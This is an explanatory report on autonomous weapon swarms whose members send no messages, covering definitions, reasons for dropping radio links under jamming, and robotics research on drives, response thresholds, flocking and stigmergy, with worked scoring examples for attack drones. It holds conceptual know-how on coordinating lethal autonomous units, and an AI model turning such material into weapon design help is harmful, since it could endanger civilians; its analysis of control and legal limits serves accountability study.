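# Control and accountability for autonomous weapon swarms whose members do not communicate

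## What is a weapon swarm without communication, and why build one?

A weapon swarm without communication is a group of autonomous weapons that go out on one mission and send each other no messages. For example, a crew might launch ten small armed drones toward the same few square kilometres of ground. All ten have the same software and the same target profile, which is the set of sensed features that the software treats as marking a target. Once in the air, the drones cannot communicate with each other or with the crew. If the third drone finds a truck, the fourth receives no signal about it and may dive at the same truck. If the crew learns a minute after launch that families are sheltering in the area, it cannot send that information to the drones. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), citing New Scientist, reports that a Ukrainian manufacturer says it sent ten quadcopters toward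 the front near Bakhmut in a test much like this.

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once someone activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. This is close to what Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the standard view, which the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch share. The definition is very broad. It includes landmines and missile interceptors that have existed for decades, and Lundgren and Wood think it is too broad for most regulatory work. The breadth is useful here because the definition does not require a weapon to be sophisticated. An older British definition, since replaced, reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which would have excluded a cheap drone that dives at anything shaped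 like a truck.

A unit is one weapon in the group, such as a drone. A swarm is many units on a common mission, though writers disagree about the word's meaning. The operator link is the connection through which a person can watch, redirect or stop a unit after launch.

Autonomy and swarming are separate properties, so Lundgren and Wood treat swarming as an optional addition to their base definition. A single landmine is autonomous but is not a swarm. Conversely, some Ukrainian swarm products leave the choice of target to people. In blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026), Alex Fink, chief executive of the drone-software company Swarmer, says that his systems send several drones into an area, and then either pilots attack manually or operators choose the targets and the drones carry out the strikes.

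### Three kinds of missing communication

"No communication" can mean that operators have no link to the units, that the units send each other no messages, or that the units cannot sense each other, so each one flies as if it were alone. Discussions of drones often treat these as the same thing, but none of them follows from the others.

An operator can lose contact with a group whose members still exchange data. Kallenborn's 2020 study for the US Air Force, *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, notes that the operator's channel may use different frequencies from the channel between drones, or a different method altogether. A jammer can therefore cut one and miss the other. An operator can also stay in contact with a group whose members exchange no data. *Designing for Doctrine*, Captain Enloe's 2021 essay for the US Air Force's Air University, describes the drone light shows at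 big sporting events as one central system that feeds each drone its position. The drones look like a flock, but none of them needs information from its neighbour.

Drones can also coordinate by watching each other, without sending messages. Russia's V2U attack drones have wings of different colours, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. A red drone might have the highest-priority target and an orange drone the next-highest. If the orange drone's camera shows that the red one has missed, the orange one takes over its target. The same article describes Pasika, a Ukrainian system whose drones communicate by radio and circle over an area until an operator orders them to strike.

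| | Operator link works | No operator link |
|---|---|---|
| Units exchange messages | Pasika drones, which wait for an operator's order (The Straits Times) | A networked swarm after jamming has cut only the operator's channel |
| Units sense each other but exchange no messages | A flock that keeps its spacing by sensors and that a commander can re-route in flight | Drones that follow each other by wing colour, on a flight that nobody can call off |
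| Units neither message nor sense each other | Light-show drones that take every position from a central computer (Enloe) | The ten drones |

All six combinations are possible. The hardest questions about control and blame arise when units have no link to an operator and exchange no messages with each other.

Autonomy and the lack of an operator link are separate properties. An unguided artillery rocket has no link, but it is not autonomous, because it flies to a point that a person chose. The US definition of autonomous weapons expressly includes those whose operators can override them. The reason the link is missing also matters. A crew that launches drones without radios knows beforehand that it cannot intervene after launch and can plan for that, while a crew that loses the link to jamming halfway through may have been counting on it.

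### The dispute over the word "swarm"

On the strictest usage, the ten drones are not a swarm. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, a paper on European military research, defines swarms by their internal communication and coordination. She suggests the name "proto-swarms" for attacks that use many systems at once without internal coordination. Kallenborn makes nearly the same distinction. In his definition, the drones in a swarm change their behaviour in response to communication with one another. He calls a group without that communication "drones en masse", whose actions human planners coordinate either live or in advance through preprogrammed behaviour.

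Other writers do not require the members of a swarm to communicate. *Report on Applied Research Directions and Future Opportunities for Swarm Systems* (Hepworth, Yaxley and colleagues, 2022), written for the Australian Army, cites a definition in which swarm behaviour arises from simple rules that individuals follow, with no central coordination. The Straits Times goes further and says the simplest swarms need only some way to avoid all attacking the same target.

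This disagreement is partly about what "communication" means, more than what "swarm" means. Hepworth and colleagues also write that effective communication is "imperative" to all swarming behaviour, apparently in agreement with Verbruggen and Kallenborn, but they adopt a scheme that defines communication broadly. It includes direct messages, signals that one agent leaves in the environment for others to find (stigmergy, the way ants lay scent trails), and recognising what another agent is doing from its motion. A V2U drone whose camera picks up another's movements is arguably receiving a communication under that scheme, but probably not under Kallenborn's definition, in which drones share information.

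An observer cannot always tell whether a group of drones is interconnected or centrally controlled, because the two could look the same from outside. About a thousand drones drew moving pictures at the 2018 Winter Olympics. Kallenborn cites the display to illustrate what interconnected swarms can do, while Enloe gives the Olympic shows as his example of central control.

From here on, this report uses "swarm" in the broad sense, to mean many units on a common mission, whether or not they communicate. The narrow sense marks a technical difference that an enemy can exploit, but it excludes the case at issue here. Ten unconnected drones are just as dangerous to someone beneath them whether or not specialists call them a swarm. However, findings about networked swarms do not automatically apply to swarms whose members do not communicate. Much of Verbruggen's concern about unpredictability, for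 instance, is about units that respond to each other. Ten drones that cannot sense each other have far fewer interactions of that sort, though a flaw in their shared software could still make all ten fail in the same way.

### Command structures, with and without a channel

Verbruggen distinguishes four ways to organise a swarm. Under centralised control, one leader commands every unit. Under hierarchical coordination, tasks pass down through several layers. Under coordination by consensus, the units decide among themselves who does what, without a leader, for instance through a vote or an auction. Under emergent coordination, each unit responds to the units around it, and these responses produce the group's behaviour without a leader or a vote.

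The centralised arrangements find good-enough solutions quickly, and their behaviour is easier to predict. But they distribute commands slowly and fail badly if the leader is lost. The decentralised ones, consensus and emergent coordination, are easy to enlarge, need little bandwidth and have no single point of failure. However, each unit acts only on local information, and Verbruggen judges these arrangements less predictable.

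The ten drones fit none of the four types of coordination. Coordination by a leader, a hierarchy or a vote needs a working communication channel during the mission. Emergent coordination can work without messages if the units can sense one another, so a group like the V2Us arguably fits that type. If the drones cannot sense one another either, their only coordination is what the crew set up before launch: common software, a shared plan and perhaps a separate area for each drone. One could describe this as centralised control that stops at take-off, because the planner can divide the work in advance but nobody can change the division afterwards.

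The group also loses one of the main attractions Verbruggen lists for swarms, that other units can take over when one fails, because none of the ten drones can detect whether another has failed. The crew can compensate only by sending more drones than the job should need, and some of those will probably be wasted on targets that another drone has already hit.

### Why leave the radio out?

Given those losses, the military case for such a group depends mostly on the drawbacks of radio links and how easily an enemy can disrupt them.

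Jamming is the most pressing reason to build a swarm that does not communicate, and the clearest numbers come from Ukraine. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that onboard guidance for the last stretch of flight raised the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. One or two drones can then often do the work of eight or nine. Such guidance needs neither a stable radio link nor a highly skilled pilot, and the front is frequently short of both. These figures are good evidence for guidance that survives a lost link, but not for autonomous target selection, because the systems CSIS studied did not cover the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it.

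Some builders seem to have left out radio communication entirely. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that investigators who examined Russian drones after strikes in the Zaporizhzhia region found onboard computers that selected targets, but no communication antennas. Jamming radio contact doesn't stop a drone that doesn't need it, though jamming satellite navigation can still defeat a drone that depends on it. To navigate without satellites, the V2U compares live camera images with stored photographs of the terrain.

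Communication links between units give an enemy more ways to attack. Kallenborn points out that an enemy can disrupt the communication between drones in a swarm or exploit weaknesses in the algorithms that govern it, but can't do either to drones en masse. Verbruggen mentions electromagnetic weapons that can disable, alter or take over a system, and says that having no single point of failure helps protect against them.

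Even without enemy interference, real-time updates from every unit in a large swarm take a lot of bandwidth, and passing everything through a leader causes delay. Verbruggen concludes that operators often cannot expect reliable contact with each unit. Better communications equipment, sensors and processors would also add weight and cost to units whose appeal is that an army can afford many of them.

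A swarm without communication is also easier to build. Kallenborn writes that almost anyone can launch commercial drones en masse, but that getting them to communicate and adjust to each other is a significant technical challenge, particularly for non-state groups. Technical difficulty therefore may not limit the spread of these weapons. Saving labour is another reason to build such a swarm. The Straits Times reports that even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, unless it follows a preprogrammed path.

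Still, an armed force under heavy jamming can choose to protect the communication link instead of removing it. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes groups of cargo drones that fly without GPS and stay connected to a single control interface through what the ministry calls secure communications. The operator marks an area on a map, software works out the routes, and the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. The ministry is promoting the technology, so its claims about resistance to jamming deserve some caution, and cargo runs are a less demanding test than attacks.

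Enloe bases his case for self-reliance on military doctrine. The US Air Force aims for centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution, meaning that senior commanders set the purpose and the people closest to the fight work out how to achieve it. A swarm that needs a constant feed from a central computer cannot work that way, because someone has to relay a specific order to every member. He thinks linking all the drones together does not solve the problem, since each may then depend on the network and stop functioning without continuous updates. He compares the drones with a human pilot, who can follow a coastline when GPS fails and does not need an order to avoid hitting the lead aircraft. A drone with inertial navigation, a map, an altimeter and a known starting point can likewise navigate within some margin of error. If the drones also follow a few rules for staying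 close to their neighbours without colliding, Enloe thinks the group can take a mission-type order, which states the goal and leaves the method open, and carry on after losing members or contact.

He concedes that execution "may not be as precise", but doubts that war requires such precision. He also wants commanders to be able to re-route the drones in flight, so his essay supports units that can work without a link, but not removing the link altogether.

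The analogy with the pilot is the weakest part of the argument. Decentralised execution works among people because a subordinate understands the commander's goal and can tell when the order no longer serves it. Verbruggen wrote in 2019 that machines could not grasp an operator's intent in this way. Software has improved a great deal since, but a drone that follows a few fixed rules still has no representation of the reason for the order.

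Enloe's examples mostly concern navigation and spacing, where a drone that loses precision arrives late or somewhat off course. A weapon that selects its own targets can kill the wrong people if it loses precision, and the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law) limits its use. Distinction requires attackers to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker should expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require attackers to take all feasible steps to avoid or reduce harm to civilians, including giving a warning where circumstances permit.

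## How can drives and simple rules steer a weapon on its own?

A unit with no operator link and no messages from its neighbours can act only on what its sensors detect and what its software contained at launch. That software can be as simple as a stimulus-response rule, which ties a sensed condition directly to an action. A pressure mine follows such a rule without any software, exploding when something heavy enough presses on it. A drone that dives whenever its camera image matches the target profile follows one too, although recognising a truck takes far more computing than registering a weight.

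Most published research on this kind of control is about laboratory robots and simulated battles, because armies and manufacturers seldom publish their weapons' code. This research explains how a machine can steer itself by rules and drives, but it is not evidence of what software any particular drone runs.

### Reacting without a plan

In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the cyberneticist Valentino Braitenberg imagined small carts with two light sensors at the front and a motor on each of two wheels. In one cart, each sensor connects to the wheel on its own side, and more light makes that wheel turn faster. A lamp on the left speeds up the left wheel, so the cart turns right, away from the lamp. In a second cart, the wires cross, so the same lamp speeds up the right wheel and the cart turns towards the lamp, accelerating as it gets closer. Someone watching would probably call the second cart aggressive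 and the first timid, though they differ only in their wiring.

A robot with several jobs also needs a way to settle conflicts between its rules. According to Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), most AI researchers in the mid-1980s thought a mobile robot should have three parts: a sensing system that builds a model of the world, a planning system that decides what to do, and an execution system that does it. Rodney Brooks proposed an alternative, known as subsumption, in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). It stacks layers of control that all run at the same time. Brooks listed eight levels of competence, starting with avoiding contact with objects, then wandering without hitting anything, then exploring. At the highest level, the robot reasons about how objects behave and changes its plans accordingly. A higher layer can suppress the output of a lower one,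 but the lower layer keeps running, so a robot whose map-building fails can still avoid walls.

In Brooks's scheme, the rule against hitting things is in the bottom layer, so higher layers can override it. That suits a robot that sometimes has to push a box. It would be a bad place for a weapon's rule about keeping away from people, because a layer for pursuing targets could suppress it just when it was needed.

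In *Motor Schema-Based Mobile Robot Navigation*, Arkin blended behaviours instead of ranking them. A motor schema is one simple behaviour, such as heading for a goal or avoiding an obstacle, and several run at once. Each produces a velocity, as though the goal were pulling on the robot and the obstacles were pushing it away. The robot adds these velocities and follows the result. If one schema produces a velocity of 3 metres per second east and another produces 4 metres per second north, the robot travels at 5 metres per second in a direction between the two. If one produces 3 east and another 3 west, the robot stops. A machine can therefore do something that none of its rules specifies, even if it has only two rules and both are readable.

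### Drives in a simulated battle

A drive is a weighted tendency, such as to stay in an area or approach an object, that competes with other tendencies to set a unit's next action. This engineering term implies no feeling or intention. Research papers use even more human words, including "personality" and "impatience", but these also refer to numbers in a program.

The clearest military example is a pair of combat simulations that Andrew Ilachinski wrote at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a US research organisation. *A Concise User's Guide to ISAAC-FL* (Ilachinski, 1997) describes the earlier one, ISAAC, as a "toy model" of land combat. Red and blue agents, each representing a soldier or vehicle, move around a grid and typically try to reach the other side's flag. Ilachinski wanted to know whether familiar battlefield patterns, such as flanking, could arise from simple rules followed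 by each agent.

In the successor program, as Ilachinski, in *EINSTein*, explains, each agent has a "personality" of six weights. They set how strongly it moves towards or away from healthy friends, healthy enemies, injured friends, injured enemies, its own flag and the enemy flag. Each weight lies between −1 and 1, and their sizes, ignoring minus signs, add up to 1, so strengthening one drive weakens the others. At every time step the program calculates a penalty, Z, for each square the agent could move to, including the one it already occupies:

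Z = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄) / (√2 · r) + w₅ · (a′/a) + w₆ · (b′/b)

Here w₁ to w₆ are the six weights in the order above. The sensor range is r, and d₁ to d₄ are the average distances from the candidate square to each of the four kinds of agent within that range. The agent is now at distances a and b from its own flag and the enemy flag, and would be at distances a′ and b′ after the move. The agent takes the move with the lowest penalty. A positive weight makes the penalty grow with distance and so draws the agent closer, while a negative weight drives it away. If several moves score almost equally well, the program picks one at random.

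The formula affects behaviour as much as the weights do, in ways that the list of weights doesn't show. Because d₁ to d₄ are averages, twenty enemies influence an agent no more than one enemy at the same average distance. The flag terms are ratios, so a flag's influence grows as the agent approaches it. One step towards a flag cuts the ratio to 0.98 from 50 squares away, but to 0.8 from 5 squares away.

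These weights control movement, while firing follows a simpler rule. By default, an agent may shoot at any enemy within range, healthy or injured. The simulation labels the enemies, so the agent never has to identify them. A real weapon has to identify them from sensor data, and many of the worst errors are likely to arise in that step.

*EINSTein Goes to War* (Fredlake and Wang, 2008) reviewed several CNA studies that used the program. The program reproduced some known patterns, including the rule of thumb that attackers need about three times the defenders' numbers to take a defended position. Fredlake and Wang rejected at least one other result, in which blue forces that could communicate suffered more casualties than blue forces that could not. This happened because messages helped them find and fight the enemy, but their rules did not use the messages to coordinate. The result is a reason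 not to take military advice directly from the model, including advice about doing without radios.

The agents in those studies had no memory either. An agent chasing an enemy gave up as soon as the enemy went around a corner and out of sensor range. When an agent was killed going around a corner, others nearby still went around it. Fredlake and Wang caution that users may need to remember that the agents are just "robots" programmed to react to stimuli. This behaviour is a serious flaw in a model of soldiers, but it may be fairly accurate for a cheap drone that has no memory and receives no messages from its neighbours.

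### Drives and hard limits

A smaller invented example shows what happens when two drives conflict. Suppose a drone has an assigned area and senses something outside it that partly resembles a target. Its software scores each option as follows:

Score = w₁ × closeness to the assigned area + w₂ × strength of the stimulus

Here the drone takes the action with the higher score. Staying keeps it close to its area but gives it only a weak stimulus, while leaving gives it a stronger stimulus but takes it farther from its area.

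| Option | Closeness | Stimulus | Score with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Score with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Leave | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The drone stays in its area when its drive to stay has a weight of 0.6 and the stimulus has a weight of 0.4, and it leaves when those weights are reversed. Its behavior switches when the weights are equal. Neither case is a malfunction. The drone that leaves still has a drive to stay, but the stimulus outweighs it.

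A weight of 0.6 on the area does not always keep the drone inside. If the object is just beyond the boundary, leaving has a closeness of 0.8 instead of 0.3. Leaving then scores 0.84 against 0.68 for staying, so the drone crosses the boundary. A drive to stay near an area is weakest against small departures, which may be the most common kind.

With a hard limit, unlike a drive, the software deletes every option that would take the drone outside its area before it compares any scores. No stimulus, however strong, can then make the drone choose to leave. A drive with a very large weight can look like a hard limit in testing, but a strong enough pull in the other direction will outweigh it.

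EINSTein's nearest equivalent is Ilachinski's meta-rules, which change an agent's weights when some local condition holds. One prevents an agent from advancing on the enemy flag unless enough friends are nearby. Another lets it engage only if the number of friends nearby minus the number of enemies nearby is at least a set threshold. In one of Ilachinski's sample battles, that threshold is −3 for blue and −99 for red. A red agent would therefore attack even with 99 more enemies than friends around it, so the rule would almost never stop it. Assessing such a limit on a weapon therefore requires knowing its setting as well as knowing that it exists.

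Hard limits can also conflict. Ilachinski notes that the full set of meta-rules needs extra logic to resolve ambiguities during a run. For example, a drone may be forbidden both to leave its area and to fly near a certain building. Its designer must specify in advance what it does if every available move would break one of these rules.

The software also checks a limit only against its own measurements. A drone that has lost satellite navigation and misjudged its position can stay within its permitted area on its internal map while flying over a village outside that area. Commanders who use area and time limits to control a weapon therefore depend partly on the accuracy of its navigation and clock.

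### Drives that build up over time

EINSTein's agents in the CNA studies responded only to the present moment. Parker's *Adaptive Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Teams* describes ALLIANCE, a control system in which drives build up over time. Parker designed it for small and medium-sized teams whose robots can fail without warning, and tested it on physical robots pushing a box. Parker's *ALLIANCE* reports a second laboratory test in which robots cleaned up mock hazardous waste.

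Each robot has a separate "motivation" for each task it can do, such as finding a spill or moving it. The motivation starts at zero and rises while the robot's sensors indicate that the task still needs doing. When it passes a threshold, the robot takes up the task and blocks its other tasks, though basic behaviours like collision avoidance can keep running. Parker calls the speed of the rise "impatience". The motivation rises more slowly while the robot is receiving messages that a teammate is working on the task, but only for a limited time, after which the faster rate returns if the task is still undone.

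As an invented example, suppose the threshold is 10. A robot whose motivation rises by 2 per second starts work after 5 seconds. If a teammate's messages slow the rise to 0.5 per second, the robot waits 20 seconds, which gives the teammate a chance to finish.

"Acquiescence" is the opposite tendency, to give up a task, and it grows while a robot works without success. After a reasonable try, the robot abandons the task if another robot takes over, and it eventually abandons the task even if none does. This stops a broken robot from spending the whole mission on a job it cannot do.

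ALLIANCE uses communication, with each robot regularly broadcasting what it is doing. Parker would have accepted other ways for robots to detect each other's actions, but thought the sensors of the time were often not good enough to tell what another robot was doing. The coloured wings on Russia's V2U drones are one way to make that recognition easier. Parker also assumed that communications might fail. If a robot hears nothing from a teammate for a set period, it treats that teammate as out of action and its own impatience returns to the faster rate. A robot that never receives messages would therefore behave as though it were working alone, except where its sensors showed that a task was already complete.

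Unlike an agent in EINSTein, an ALLIANCE robot can respond differently to the same scene at different times, which is the important difference for a weapon. It might ignore a task after one minute and take it up after ten, although nothing around it has changed. An attack drone with a similar mechanism could require less evidence to strike the longer it had searched without finding anything, even though a long search does not justify a lower standard. A drive modelled on acquiescence could also make it abandon a fruitless search. Testing the drone's response to a single photograph would reveal neither tendency, because both depend on how long it has been flying.

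### Thresholds and chance

In ALLIANCE, a task is inactive below a sharp threshold and active above it. Biologists studying ants and bees have used a more gradual version, in which a stronger stimulus makes action more likely but not certain. Bonabeau, Deneubourg and Theraulaz (1998) modelled insect workers with different fixed thresholds, so that those with low thresholds begin a task at a weaker stimulus. The lecture slides *Division of Labor* give removing corpses as an example. If the usual workers fall behind, the stimulus grows until it passes the thresholds of others, who then join in.

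A common formula for the probability of acting is:

P = s² / (s² + θ²)

The strength of the stimulus is s, and θ (theta) is the response threshold. If s is 2, the probability that a unit acts is 0.8 for a threshold of 1, 0.5 for a threshold of 2, and 0.2 for a threshold of 4. The probability is always 0.5 when the stimulus equals the threshold.

"Threshold" is a slightly misleading word, because any stimulus gives the unit some chance of acting. The unit with a threshold of 4 will probably not respond to a stimulus of 2 on a single decision. But if its software makes ten independent decisions while the stimulus lasts, the chance that it acts at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If a weapon repeatedly assesses the same ambiguous object, the number of assessments can matter as much as the threshold.

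Designers can make the response sharper by raising the exponent from 2 to 8. A threshold of 4 and a stimulus of 2 then give a probability of about 0.4% per decision and about 4% over ten decisions, which is much safer but still not a hard limit.

Thresholds can also change with experience. *Response threshold reinforcements and division of labour in insect societies* (Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg, 1998) describes a model in which a worker's threshold for a task falls when it performs the task and rises when it does not. If reusable armed drones worked this way, two that were identical at launch could respond differently to the same object a few hours later. A drone that destroys itself in its first attack would have less opportunity to change, though its threshold could still rise while it waited.

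### Written rules and learned behaviour

An engineer can inspect a written rule before launch. In the example of the drone and its area, anyone who knows the formula and the weights can calculate when the drone will leave. Real systems may have many more settings. Ilachinski counts roughly 28 for each ISAAC agent, excluding communications and command. Adamatzky (2002), in *ISAAC*, warns that tiny changes to individual rules can drastically change the pattern a whole group forms. Still, each setting has a name and a known function.

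ISAAC and EINSTein can both choose the weights automatically with a genetic algorithm, a search method that tries many sets of weights, keeps those that score best on a chosen mission, and combines and alters them to produce new sets. The weights it finds depend heavily on how the mission is scored. The 1997 guide to ISAAC lists ten measures that a user can combine into a score, including time to the goal, casualties on each side and hits on friendly forces. None of them covers harm to civilians, because the model contains only red and blue combatants, so the search cannot select weights for avoiding that harm.

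Fredlake and Wang add that weights bred in this way may be too complicated for an analyst to interpret. They give the example of a force that succeeds only with certain values of "advancing towards enemy", where those values have no obvious meaning in the real world. But the weights that EINSTein breeds have labels, so the user can see which one refers to the enemy flag, even if it is unclear why that value works so well.

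Many newer learned systems have no such labels. A learned policy is a program that turns sensor readings into actions using numbers set during training. A neural network may have millions of these numbers, and usually no single one stands for "stay in the area". The network may still behave as if it had such a drive. To estimate the drive's strength, people mostly have to watch what the system does in different situations.

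That kind of inference is hard even with two drives. Suppose an observer knows the scoring formula from the earlier example but not the weights, and sees the drone stay when the object is far outside its area. The observer can conclude only that the weight on the area exceeds 0.5. A drone with a weight of 0.6 and one with a weight of 0.95 would both stay in that test, but if the object were just beyond the boundary, the first would leave and the second would stay. A learned policy is harder still to infer, because it may not follow such a formula and may respond quite differently to two situations that look alike to a tester. More tests narrow the possibilities, but only for the kinds of situation the testers thought to include.

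Designers can combine the two approaches by putting a written limit around a learned policy. The network outputs a move, and a short, readable piece of code blocks any move that would take the drone outside its area. This works best for things the drone can measure directly, such as elapsed time. It works less well for a rule like "never attack an ambulance", because the software can apply the rule only after recognising the ambulance. If a trained image classifier labels the ambulance as a military truck, the rule won't block the attack.

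## How do separate units serve one mission without exchanging messages?

A single unit can act on its own rules and drives, but a group must also divide the work. Ten units with the same software and similar views of the ground may all choose the same object and ignore nine others. Messages could resolve this quickly, but without them the units can rely on tasks divided before launch, built-in differences between units, what they see of each other, or traces they leave in their surroundings. Most real groups would probably combine several of these.

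### Dividing the work before launch

Suppose ten inspection drones each have enough battery to photograph one of ten objects, and each picks its object at random. The chance that one drone misses a given object is 0.9, so the chance that all ten miss it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. On average, the drones miss about 3.5 objects, photograph about 3.9 exactly once, and photograph about 2.6 more than once.

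A planner can prevent duplicated work by assigning each drone its own object before take-off. No drone needs to know what the others are doing, but the planner has to know where the objects are. A planner who knows only the general area can assign each drone a separate strip of it. One strip may then contain five objects and the next none, and the drones can't rebalance the work in flight.

Advance assignment also leaves an object untouched whenever a drone is lost, but on average it misses fewer objects than random choice. If each drone has an 80% chance of arriving, assignment leaves an average of two objects untouched, compared with about 4.3 for random choice.

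Messages help most when the group has spares. Say the planner sends twelve drones for the ten objects. Without messages, the planner must decide beforehand which two objects get a second drone, and an average of about 1.7 objects still go unphotographed. If the drones could report losses and redirect the spares in flight, the average would fall to about 0.7. A duplicate visit by an inspection drone only wastes battery charge, but a second strike on the same place may kill people who came to help after the first, which also raises legal questions.

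### Identical programs, different behaviour

In *Cooperation without Communication* (1986), Michael Genesereth, Matthew Ginsberg and Jeffrey Rosenschein used payoff tables from game theory to study how well rational agents can do without communicating. One of their ideas was to consider which decision procedure an agent should follow, instead of which single action it should take. Two agents that face the same situation and follow the same procedure will take the same action, so they can ignore every outcome in which they act differently and pick the best of the rest. In a prisoner's dilemma, each agent does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both betray than if both cooperate. This reasoning favours cooperation there, because it leaves only those two outcomes to compare.

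It's debatable whether people can reason this way about each other, since no two people think identically. The assumption of identical reasoning is close to true for ten drones running copies of one program. But the argument helps only when the same action suits every unit. If two drones should go to different objects, the same procedure with the same data sends both to the same object. The drones need some difference to break the tie, such as in serial number, starting position, random draw or response threshold.

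Thresholds can also provide a reserve, as with the insects that join in removing corpses when the usual workers fall behind. Suppose ten cleaning robots have sharp thresholds, from 1 to 10 units of litter, in a room where litter grows by one unit per minute and the most sensitive robot can keep up alone. If that robot breaks down, the second one starts a minute later, even though no robot has reported the loss.

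This arrangement fails if the stimulus rises suddenly. Twelve units of litter arriving at once would activate all ten robots. It also fails if the work doesn't reduce the stimulus. A burnt-out truck may still match a target profile after the first attack, so the remaining drones might attack it too, one after another.

Differences between units can develop during operation. In *Division of labor in a group of robots inspired by ants' foraging behavior* (Labella, Dorigo and Deneubourg, 2006), robots adjusted their own tendency to work using only local information. *Adaptive division of labour*, a page from Swarm-bots, the research project behind the experiments, describes four Lego robots that rested in a nest, each with some probability per second of leaving to look for objects. That probability rose when the robot brought an object back and fell when it failed. After 40 minutes, across ten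 runs, most robots had either a high probability of leaving (above 0.042) or a very low one (below 0.007). The researchers called the two groups foragers and loafers.

In simulations with two to eight robots, the share of foragers rose when objects were more common and fell when the group was larger. The group adjusted its workforce without any robot counting the others. This is useful because each robot tends to retrieve fewer objects as a group grows, as Labella, Dorigo and Deneubourg point out in *Self-Organised Task Allocation in a Group of Robots*. Faster robots were also more likely to become foragers, although nothing in the program measured speed. In *Division of Labour in Groups of Robots*, Labella later applied the mechanism to sensor networks that have a communication channel but may overload it.

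A group's earlier conditions can affect how its members later divide the work. Some simulated groups spent an hour with few objects and then got eight times as many. They settled into a different mix of foragers and loafers than groups that had the higher number from the start, and both mixes looked stable. Swarm-bots attributes this to sensitivity to initial conditions but leaves the exact cause open. A test that always starts with fresh robots would miss this effect.

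### Watching the other units

The best-known rules for moving as a group come from computer animation. In *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* (1987), Craig Reynolds made simulated birds flock by giving each one three rules that refer only to its neighbours:

- Separation: steer away from neighbours that are too close.
- Alignment: match the neighbours' speed and direction.
- Cohesion: steer towards the middle of the nearby group.

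No bird in a flock has a map of the flock or a leader to follow. If one bird turns to avoid a tower, its neighbours partly match the turn, and then their neighbours do. The change can reach birds that never saw the tower, giving them some of the benefit of a warning even though no bird sent one.

Errors spread by the same path. If one of a unit's three neighbours is 30 degrees off course because of a navigation fault, averaging their headings shifts the unit's heading by 10 degrees. The three rules also don't specify a destination or a task. A designer has to add those, and they then compete with the flocking rules just as drives compete within a single unit.

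Robots can coordinate with much less information than Reynolds's birds. In *Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, Gauci, Chen and colleagues (2014) wanted small wheeled robots to gather in one cluster. Each robot had one sensor, which detected only whether another robot was straight ahead. The robot turned on the spot when it detected another and otherwise drove backwards along a circle. The robots had no memory and did no arithmetic.

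The team ran 30 trials with 40 robots, each lasting 15 minutes. All 40 robots ended up in one cluster in 27 trials, and all but one did in two others. In the remaining trial, the robots split into groups of 25 and 15, which merged about three minutes after the researchers restarted them. In simulation, every group of up to 1,000 robots gathered. The rule also worked with a faulty sensor, as long as the probability of missing a real robot and the probability of detecting a nonexistent one added up to less than about 0.6.

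Sensing range mattered more. Simulated groups of 100 robots did almost as well when the range was only 30% of the greatest possible starting distance between two robots, but at 10% they typically finished nearly as scattered as they had begun. Gauci and colleagues also proved that no controller of this type can guarantee gathering if the range is limited. In one of their counterexamples, three robots are in a line, each just within range of the next. The middle robot sees one neighbour and drives towards it, leaving the third out of range and spinning on the spot forever.

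Even with unlimited range, successful trials did not prove that larger groups of robots would always gather. Daymude, Harasha and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation* that the existing proof covered only one robot joining another. They found arrangements of more than three robots that never gather if the robots move without error, though small errors in movement can free them.

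A unit that watches its neighbours can also misinterpret what it sees. In *Communication in Reactive Multiagent Robotic Systems*, Balch and Arkin (1994) programmed searching robots to repel each other so they would spread out. In a demonstration, a robot called Ren searched while a second robot, Stimpy, stood inactive nearby. Ren kept away from Stimpy's side of the room, where the last object lay. The design relied on Stimpy to search that side, and without communication nothing corrected for its inactivity. A person eventually herded Ren towards the object by holding his hands near its ultrasonic sensors.

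The demonstration relied on communication more than it appears to. The robots had no suitable sensor for recognising each other, so the researchers simulated one using shared files of robot positions, revealing a position only when it came within sensor range.

### Coordinating through the surroundings

Units that can't see each other can still respond to each other's work. The French biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé named this stigmergy in 1959, after studying how termites build. *From Local Actions to Global Tasks* (Beckers, Holland and Deneubourg, 1994) explains that termites first drop mud balls at random. Each ball carries a little scent, which makes other termites more likely to drop theirs nearby. Small columns form, and their tops lean together into arches. *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (Theraulaz and Bonabeau, 1999) calls this quantitative stigmergy, because a stronger trace makes the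 response more likely. In qualitative stigmergy, different kinds of trace set off different actions.

Beckers and colleagues tested the idea with one to five robots and 81 pucks in a square arena 2.5 metres wide. The robots had no radio or infrared link. Each one drove straight, pushing any pucks in its path, and turned through a random angle when it met an obstacle. When it was pushing three or more pucks, a switch made it back away and set off in another direction. Eventually all 81 pucks were in a single pile.

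A robot's switch could not distinguish a pile of three pucks from a pile of thirty, but larger piles still tended to grow because of their geometry. A robot takes pucks from a pile only by clipping its edge, and usually adds them by hitting the pile more squarely. A bigger pile is a wider obstacle, so it gains pucks more often and loses them slightly less often, and each gain makes the next one more likely.

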